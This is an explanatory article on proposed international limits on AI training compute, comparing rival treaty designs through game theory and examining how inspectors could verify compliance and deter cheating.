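# International agreements on AI training compute: how states and firms choose among rival sets of rules

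## Compute limits and the games used to study agreements

An international agreement on AI training compute would limit how much computing power states or companies may use to train an AI model. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does its task well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers and campaigners propose such limits because they fear that the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, could help people make weapons or could escape human control. No agreement limiting training compute appears to exist as of December 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported in September that US President Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown,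 and that the executive who proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach.

### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the length of the run, with a discount for idle time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and are busy 40 per cent of the time would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in 100 days. These figures are invented, but the total falls between two real thresholds. The European Union's AI Act singles out models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶. An inspector who can count the chips and knows how long they ran can make the same estimate, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how dangerous a model is.

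Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that researchers had made since 2023 and found that most of them regulate models above some quantity of training compute. Compute is an appealing measure partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. It is also "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work: large data centres are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and the chips sold can be counted. Few companies make advanced chips, and few states and firms can afford enough of them, so the rules would apply to a small number of parties and be easier to write and police. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres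 and chip factories will have the resources to build the first artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks).

Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, though. Scaling laws are patterns in past data and could fail to hold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so the models that fall under a fixed threshold get stronger each year. Scholefield and colleagues cite one draft treaty that would have its parties review the threshold at least annually, and other researchers who would revise it as often as every couple of months. There is also a dispute about which compute to count. A threshold on the main training run misses compute spent on improving the model afterwards and on *inference*, which is running the finished model. Katzke and Futerman add that control would become harder if developers learned to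 spread a frontier training run over many smaller sites, because inspectors could no longer simply look for the few largest data centres.

The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Regulators have no standard measure of training data quality, struggle to express a model's design as a number, and cannot reliably predict capabilities before training. Most advocates therefore treat a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out the models worth testing. Any threshold that rivals agree on will lose its meaning over time, so they must also settle who may change it and how. The number of chips matters as well as their use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which growing compute shortens the time a secret defector needs to catch up with a frozen frontier. In one illustrative example, countries can sustain a pause only through month 18.9.

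### Equilibrium, the Pareto frontier and the no-agreement payoff

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each party gives every possible outcome a *payoff*, a number that is higher the more the party likes that outcome. A combination of choices is an *equilibrium* if no party can gain by changing only its own choice. In a treaty, the complete package of terms is called a *rule set*. Similarly, a rule set is an *agreement equilibrium* if no party gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond.

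A party's *no-agreement payoff* is what it expects to get if talks fail and the race continues, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that would give it less. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of agreements that the parties cannot change to benefit one of them without hurting another.

In the tables below, the row state's payoff comes first.

### Prisoner's Dilemma: the temptation to cheat

| | State 2 limits compute | State 2 races |
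|---|---|---|
| **State 1 limits compute** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 keeps to the limit, State 1 gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 0 by keeping to the limit and 1 by racing. State 1 therefore does better by racing whatever State 2 does. The same is true for State 2, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping to the limit. Both states racing is the game's only equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950.

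The *enforcement problem* in a compute agreement is that each state, having signed, would like to run a secret data centre while the other complies. Promises alone do not help, because each state does better by racing whether or not the other keeps its word. The parties need monitoring and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The popular argument is that if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument and rejects the description. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China and finds that each ends up sabotaging the other, although cooperation would give the most economic growth. The Dutch defence minister,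 Ruben Brekelmans, also used the term in February 2026, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, but he was talking about restrictions on military uses of AI, not limits on compute.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents catastrophe from misuse, war or loss of control.

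If the other country stays on the baseline path, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but brings a loss of c from catastrophe. When the gain exceeds c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is larger, neither country wants to accelerate first. But if the other country is already accelerating, a country bears the loss c whatever it does, so accelerating is always the better reply. The race therefore remains an equilibrium however large c is, and raising c only adds a second, better equilibrium in which both countries stay on the baseline path.

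Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 1.5. With c at 1, mutual restraint gives each country 7 and a lone accelerator gets 7.5, so the restraint breaks down. With c at 2, the lone accelerator gets 6.5 and restraint can hold. Nothing about the technology or the prize has changed between the two cases, only how bad both governments believe an accident would be. (Abraham and colleagues assume that the two share the same beliefs, and that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI.)

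### Stag Hunt: the fear that the other will not join

With the higher cost, the game is a *Stag Hunt*. The story comes from Rousseau: hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call the same structure a trust dilemma, and the table uses their numbers. (Their own table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order here is reversed.)

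| | State 2 limits compute | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 limits compute** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 2 limits its compute, State 1 gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing, so it has no incentive to cheat. But if State 1 expects State 2 to race, its best response is to race too. Mutual limits and mutual racing are both equilibria, and although both states prefer mutual limits, mistrust can lead them to race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI. If it also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, and considers that outcome equally disastrous, it will build.

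If p is the probability that the other state keeps to the limit, limiting compute yields 10p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Limiting is better once p exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient. That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 10 when both states limit compute. If that payoff were 3, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of the other; in the invented RAND example with c at 2, each would need to be more than 75 per cent sure. So even if the race is a Stag Hunt, verification may have to be quite reliable.

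Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Under this assumption, they argue, racing invites a preventive war, a loss of control, or a seizure of power at home. They do not claim that every AI race has this form, and their argument does not apply if AI is expected to bring large but ordinary advantages. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also choose the Stag Hunt, but for a wider reason. Many countries can use the same AI model at once, and the United States and China would both gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous misunderstandings. Because the stag in their game stands for cooperation on AI in general, their paper is weaker evidence on whether either country would accept a cap on training.

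*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), includes both games in one model. Two states can race or pause, and the risk of catastrophe from racing is set at 15 per cent. The model varies how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how far one leads the other, how much the winner gains and how certain the path to ASI is. When the states are nearly level and fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. These conditions include the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the states fear catastrophe more, the game becomes one of trust, and if they fear it more still, both pause without needing any assurance. In another case, which symmetrical tables cannot represent, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The disagreement over which game describes AI is therefore mostly about what governments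 believe, which cannot be settled mathematically.

### Battle of the Sexes: agreement on a deal, disagreement on which

In both games so far, only one agreement is possible, "limit compute", and the question is whether the parties will reach it and keep it. In a real negotiation, the parties have many possible agreements to choose from. The traditional story for this problem is about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Roussel and colleagues use two friends and two coffee shops instead, without naming the game. For compute, suppose that rule sets X and Y would both be safer than a race, that X suits State 1 better and Y suits State 2 better, and that there is no treaty unless both states choose the same one.

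| | State 2 chooses X | State 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses X** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 chooses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Without an agreement, each state gets a payoff of 1. Both states do better under either X or Y, and both agreements are equilibria on the Pareto frontier. Once X is in place, State 2 has no incentive to cheat, because leaving X would bring back the race. But before X is agreed, State 2 may hold out for Y even if it is quite sure that State 1 would honour X. This conflict over which agreement to choose is the *bargaining problem*, and better inspection does not help solve it.

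The game has a third equilibrium, in which neither state knows what the other will do and each chooses at random, picking its own favourite two thirds of the time. Neither state could raise its expected payoff if it alone changed its odds. They choose the same rules in only four cases out of nine, and each expects a payoff of about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get if they agreed on the other state's favourite.

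Writers on AI seem to have given this game much less attention than the other two. An exception is *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations. It matches capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt, and standard-setting with both the Battle of the Sexes and pure coordination, where the players have no conflicting preferences. The 15 language models tested reached the best joint outcome 80 per cent of the time in pure coordination games and 47 per cent in Battle of the Sexes games. Language models are not governments, and the scenarios also differed, but one would expect a lower rate when preferences conflict.

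Cobben and colleagues also had a language model sort a large catalogue of AI risks by game. Of the 1,612 entries, 604 involved several parties acting strategically, and these fitted an average of three games each. That average is rough because the instructions favoured inclusion. Still, the idea that one problem can involve several games suits compute agreements well, because their obstacles can come in succession. The parties have to settle on terms, then believe that the others will join, then resist cheating for years.

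Work on the later obstacles tends to make the choice of terms more pressing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by asking which would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. That is a sensible test of stability, but several rule sets may pass it, and it does not settle who should bear the heavier limits. In their textbook chapter *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, Aggarwal and Dupont write that international institutions may be the answer when states depend on one another, but that states must first find a way to create them. For training compute, the difficulty is how the parties come to adopt one agreement if several would each hold and each favours somebody different.

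## The rule sets on offer and whom each favours

In the last game, X and Y were labels for rule sets with no specified content. Real proposals differ in what they limit, how low they set the limit, who may exceed it, who inspects and who can change the terms later. Each choice shifts burdens from one party to another.

### Limits on runs, national totals or chips

The thresholds described so far apply to single training runs. A treaty could instead limit the compute that a whole country spends on training each year, or the number of AI chips it holds. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check for training runs that exceed the permitted size and data centres that exceed the permitted computing or networking capacity.

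The choice of rules matters because the United States has many more chips than China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage, which is a commentator's working figure and not a count. If it is about right, a limit on the size of single runs would still let American developers do ten maximum-size runs for every Chinese one. They could try more designs, train more specialised models and run more copies of the finished ones, so the United States would keep most of its advantage. An equal limit on each country's total training compute would remove the advantage in training. A limit on chips would go further, because the same chips also run finished models for paying customers. Cloud companies and chip makers would have the most to lose from it.

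Limits on hardware don't remove the advantage of better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a firm whose methods are a year ahead could use the permitted compute to train a model that its rivals would need three times as much compute to match. Tight compute limits therefore make secret algorithms more valuable. In response, some proposals would make firms publish their research, and others would restrict the research itself.

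### Freezes and equal ceilings

A freeze lets each party keep what it has and forbids it to add more. An equal ceiling applies one number to everybody. Suppose that the United States has 10 units of chips and China has 1:

| Rule | United States may hold | China may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present holdings | 10 | 1 |
| Both halve their holdings | 5 | 0.5 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equal ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 |

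The freeze and the halving both keep the ratio of US to Chinese chips at ten to one. Under a ceiling of 5, the United States would lose half its chips, while China would lose none and could expand its stock fivefold. Under a ceiling of 1, the United States would have to switch off nine chips in ten. If both governments think a race is dangerous enough, each could prefer any of the four rules to no agreement, but they would still rank the rules in nearly opposite orders.

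*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is the judgement of two academics, not a stated Chinese position. If they are right, China would prefer no agreement to a lasting freeze on chips, so such a freeze is not on the Pareto frontier, though China might accept a short one.

START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, set a precedent for equal ceilings. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads and required both to give up more than 4,000. The two arsenals were similar in size, so the same limit placed about the same burden on each side. An equal ceiling on chips today would place unequal burdens on the parties because their holdings are not similar in size.

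An equal ceiling can also act as a freeze. A treaty might ban all new training runs above some size but let developers keep the larger models they have already trained. Every developer would then face the same limit in future, but the firms that trained early would keep models that nobody else may build.

### How low the limit is

Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds researchers and campaigners have proposed for international agreements vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and his co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. By these estimates, all four thresholds would have covered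 GPT-4, and the strictest would also have covered GPT-2.

A rough estimate of training costs shows whom each threshold affects. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, needs about 280,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations if it runs at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs about $840,000. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $8,400, and one of 10²⁶ about $84 million. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore limit the richest developers to runs that many start-ups and some universities could also afford. A reporting duty at 10²⁶ would spare small developers the paperwork but let big firms keep the full advantage of their larger budgets, so small developers could reasonably prefer either rule.

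### Exceptions, inspectors and vetoes

Some proposals let an international laboratory exceed the compute limit that applies to everyone else. In Bilge's version, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Membership of the laboratory then matters as much as the size of the limit. A state without frontier firms could gain a share in the most capable models by joining, while private developers would lose their most valuable product to a public body.

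The way a treaty is verified favours some states over others. Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods that a state can use alone from methods that require the state being checked to admit inspectors or adopt special hardware. A treaty that relied on satellites and espionage would suit the United States and China, which have large intelligence services, and smaller states would have to trust what those two reported. Inspectors inside data centres would help the smaller states, but they could also see trade secrets, and the leader in AI has more of these to lose.

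A right to veto changes can also favour governments that want looser rules, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Those governments can therefore get looser rules just by blocking every revision.

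### Compute thresholds already in law

Negotiators might borrow a compute threshold from existing law. The European Union presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ carry systemic risk, and its extra duties for them began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had set a US federal threshold.

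Above their thresholds, these laws require developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but none of them bans training. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ FLOP had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, but the European threshold is only a tenth of that. The laws are good precedents for using FLOP as a legal unit, but poor ones for a ban at any particular level. A treaty that made developers report training above 10²⁶ FLOP would give large developers some paperwork, while a ban at the same level would fall almost entirely on the few firms able to exceed it.

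### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. They want to postpone it, potentially for decades, until researchers can make it safe. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first report its training code, its data and the compute it expects to use. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

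The draft also controls hardware. Within 120 days, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the draft's training thresholds, since an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models.

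The treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. Either member can veto the technical body's actions. The head of that body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information during inspections. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under the plan, the United States and China could each veto any of the other's training runs above 10²². The United States would keep its larger number of chips, because the draft would require monitoring of chips but wouldn't cap the total. With ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies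 of the permitted models.

Other states would accept the same limits but have no vote on the Council unless Washington and Beijing agreed to admit them. Scher and colleagues still expect most to join, encouraged by access to AI infrastructure and, if they refuse, pressed by sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement like the one that already lets international inspectors visit its nuclear sites.

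The draft would in effect freeze the group of developers that own large models. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could go on selling access to them, but a new firm could not legally train one on the same scale. This would protect some Chinese firms as well as American ones, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run and modify them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall weights already published, so those models would remain available, though users could retrain them only up to the limit. Firms with better algorithms would probably lose the most, because the draft restricts research on new methods and inspectors from a rival state would check the code of the larger training runs.

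### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder rule set than the MIRI draft, which forbids developers to cross its highest compute threshold. Under their proposal, developers may go above the threshold if they submit to rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the developer's models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

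A leader could therefore stay ahead as long as its models passed, so the terms seem to suit the United States better than MIRI's do. Much would depend on who belonged to the network. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China is not on that list, although Belfield reported in 2024 that it had committed to establishing an institute. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept a pause ordered by a network it did not belong to. Other states without an institute would also be excluded, and they would have less power to object.

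The burden of proof could matter even more than membership. Tests of AI models are still unreliable, and the British institute has said that its own cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses. Luca Righetti, a researcher, wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want the developer to provide evidence that it is safe. When a test is inconclusive, as many would be, the leading developer can carry on if regulators have to show danger, but must stop if it has to show safety, which gives the follower time. Two governments could sign up to the same threshold and audits and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which would decide most cases.

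Large firms could also absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones, though a high threshold would exempt most small firms. An open-weight developer might struggle with the information security audit, which is partly meant to stop others from obtaining the weights.

### Belfield's chip regime

Belfield takes his models from nuclear policy. An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check how each country regulated frontier training. A Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Scrutiny would begin at about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would at first notify their government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually ask for approval. The United States and its allies would also set up a joint project with companies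 to carry out frontier training runs.

Belfield intends the threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a small number of the largest models. MIRI's draft also allows thresholds to move, but they are meant to keep all models below a dangerous level, and the draft treats progress in algorithms as a reason for caution.

On Belfield's account, the rules would apply to five to ten of the world's biggest companies. No university, open-source group or start-up can pay for a frontier training run, so the rules would mostly not cover small and open-weight developers. For the biggest firms, compliance costs would be small compared with the cost of training. They would have more to fear from the joint project, which Belfield expects to eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

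Among states, the terms clearly favour the United States. It would head the project that trained the best models, and the agency would grow out of cooperation among its allies. Agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's sequence for the project. China would have to admit inspectors in order to buy chips, and would still be outside the project. A state without frontier firms could gain a reliable supply of chips, but only by setting up a regulator that the agency approved. The bargain also depends on importers having no other source of comparable chips. If China learned to make equally good chips in quantity, it would have much less reason to accept, and could supply other states that refused.

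### Plan A, a verified pause

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a deal called Plan A. ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives the stages. In 2029 the United States and China stop developing new models but continue to use existing ones, and by 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. Members then let AI improve only to the level of top human experts. They keep that cap until 2040 while researchers work on safety, and then relax it. Gan lists the checks: each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train only in audited clusters.

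Plan A thus limits what AI can do, and inspectors watch compute to catch cheating, but it does not cap chip stocks. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten thousandfold by 2040. Forethought worries about what would happen to those chips if the deal collapsed. They would be an enormous asset to whoever had the most, since AI in the scenario does about 85 per cent of all work by 2035.

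Under the group's plan, all AI research becomes public, and the group expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier. The current leaders would lose much of their advantage, as would any firm with better algorithms, because it would have to publish them. The group expects the leading companies to oppose the plan. Chinese firms would probably gain if they were still behind in 2029. Open-weight developers would do badly despite the public research, because the plan bans open weights.

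Plan A has no fixed voting procedure for deciding which training methods to forbid. Each country regulates its own companies while the others watch, and governments bargain over disputed cases. If bargaining fails, they can fall back on what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own. Both sides can make this threat, but a country whose economy depends less on AI would have less to lose and could make it more believably. States without frontier firms would get access to the research, a seat in the consortium, and the chance to host data centres that the great powers built abroad. Their influence in the consortium would depend on how much the other members needed them.

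### Rules inside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building compliance checks into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor, which would control everything going in and out. This processor could prove to outsiders that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or how the training worked. If somebody tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys or even destroy the chip. The device could also disable the chip unless the owner installed regular updates, perhaps every three months.

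The device could enforce a training limit from any of the other proposals, or require several states to approve each large run. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Even with identical chips, the choice of quorum would determine nearly everything about which states benefit. If every large run needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, each would have the same veto as under the MIRI draft. If it needed any three votes from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and China, any three of the other four could approve a run without China, while China would need the support of two of them.

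A state outside the quorum might think it a bad deal to buy machines that foreigners could switch off by withholding an update. Firms with secret algorithms would do better under this system than under Plan A, because they could prove compliance without publishing anything. Unless the treaty dealt separately with older chips that lack the device, their owners might keep some hardware outside the rules, and the United States would have the most of these chips. Small developers would be little affected, since Petrie and colleagues expect the system to govern only the frontier. They also warn that the technology has unsolved problems and that early versions may be less secure. A government could not yet safely replace other kinds of inspection with it.

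### The proposals compared

Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about what their own country would lose under their plan. For most of the proposals, the gains and losses are inferred from the terms, assuming that the United States stays ahead in chips and China remains its closest follower. A government that expected its position to change soon would rank the rule sets differently. In the table, an asterisk marks each inference, and the other entries come from the proposals themselves.

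| Rule set | Limit and who decides | Leader in chips | Follower | States without frontier firms | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and approval from 10²²; United States and China decide by consensus | Gives up its lead; keeps more chips for running models* | Gets the same veto as the leader | No Council vote at first; may get access to AI infrastructure | Industry bears costs; owners of large old models gain over newcomers*; better algorithms lose value* |
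| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a compute threshold; safety institutes can order a pause | Stays ahead while its models pass* | Gains time if developers must prove safety*; needs a place in the network* | Little say without an institute* | Large firms absorb audits more easily*; open-weight developers may fail on security* |
| Belfield's chip regime | Scrutiny from about 10²⁶ FLOP; an agency certifies states for chip imports | Leads the joint training project | Must accept certification to import chips; stays outside the project at first* | Gain chips if certified | Burden falls on five to ten large firms; small and open-weight developers mostly escape it* |
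| Plan A | Cap on capability until 2040, none on chip stocks; states bargain over disputed cases | Loses secrecy; keeps its advantage in chips* | Catches up through public research* | See the research; can host data centres | Dozens of firms reach the frontier; current leaders and open-weight developers lose* |
| Rules inside the chips | Any limit the device can enforce; anyone from the owner to a quorum of states decides | May keep older chips outside the rules*; otherwise depends on the quorum* | Has a veto only if the quorum needs its vote* | Depend on foreign updates if outside the quorum* | Can prove compliance without revealing methods; small firms notice little* |

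## What makes a compute agreement hold

States can choose only among sets of rules that would hold after signing, so proposals that cannot be enforced drop out before states bargain over the rest.

### What inspectors can check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a state uses its declared compute as it claims and that it has no undeclared compute large enough to matter.

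Declared compute is easier to verify than undeclared compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. To check how the chips are used, they propose *compute accounting*. Each data centre keeps a record of its jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. A site passes if its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

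A low threshold requires far more accurate records than a high one. If a site has 10,000 H100 chips and its records account for 97 per cent of their time over a month, the chips could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in the missing 3 per cent, running at half their top speed. That is less than 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which scrutiny would begin under Belfield's proposal, but more than three quarters of a run of 10²⁴, which the MIRI draft would ban. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, which at the same speed means roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

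The table combines the main methods in the two studies.

| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does a declared site hold? | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable now |
| What did the chips compute? | Job records, with samples rerun | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Are chips meant for running models training them instead? | Limits on the data that can pass between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
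| Does a state have undeclared chips? | Tracking chips from the factory; whistleblowers, interviews and espionage | Partly usable now; reliability unknown |

Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, also describe security features inside chips and external devices that would record a chip's network traffic or power use. They think states could eventually combine these with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to form six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. But they expect a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that most of the methods they cover need years of research.

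Undeclared compute is the main gap. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few factories make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe two ways to train one model across many sites: using several large clusters, or using computers contributed by volunteers. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, though Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips would still help. Nobody yet knows whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if they do, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade.

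A treaty can make up for weak inspection with stricter rules. Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not adequately check, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off. Scher and colleagues point out that US meat plants similarly may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. However, those inspectors work for the plants' own government, while data centres would have to admit inspectors from a rival government. Switching off unchecked hardware would make a strict limit easier to enforce, but owners would have to leave chips idle, so fewer governments might want the limit.

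### The four payoffs in Gan's model

Detecting a breach is useful only if the other side can respond in time and would want to. Gan calculates this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The countries are considering a 36-month pause in which both would stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. Either could secretly break the pause.

Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These assumptions give four payoffs:

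| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

All these inputs are illustrative. Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the model's dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

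A compute agreement without inspections is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Inspections let a country discover cheating and restart its own programme in response. The threat to restart is believable because racing then gives the country a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it 0.6.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Let *m* be the average number of times per month that inspectors would find evidence of a secret programme, and let *w* be the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. If findings come at random, the chance that inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat gets 3.2 if inspectors find nothing in time and 1.0 if they find evidence, so cheating yields 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. Honesty yields 2.5, so it is at least as good as cheating if *m* is at least 0.383/*w*.

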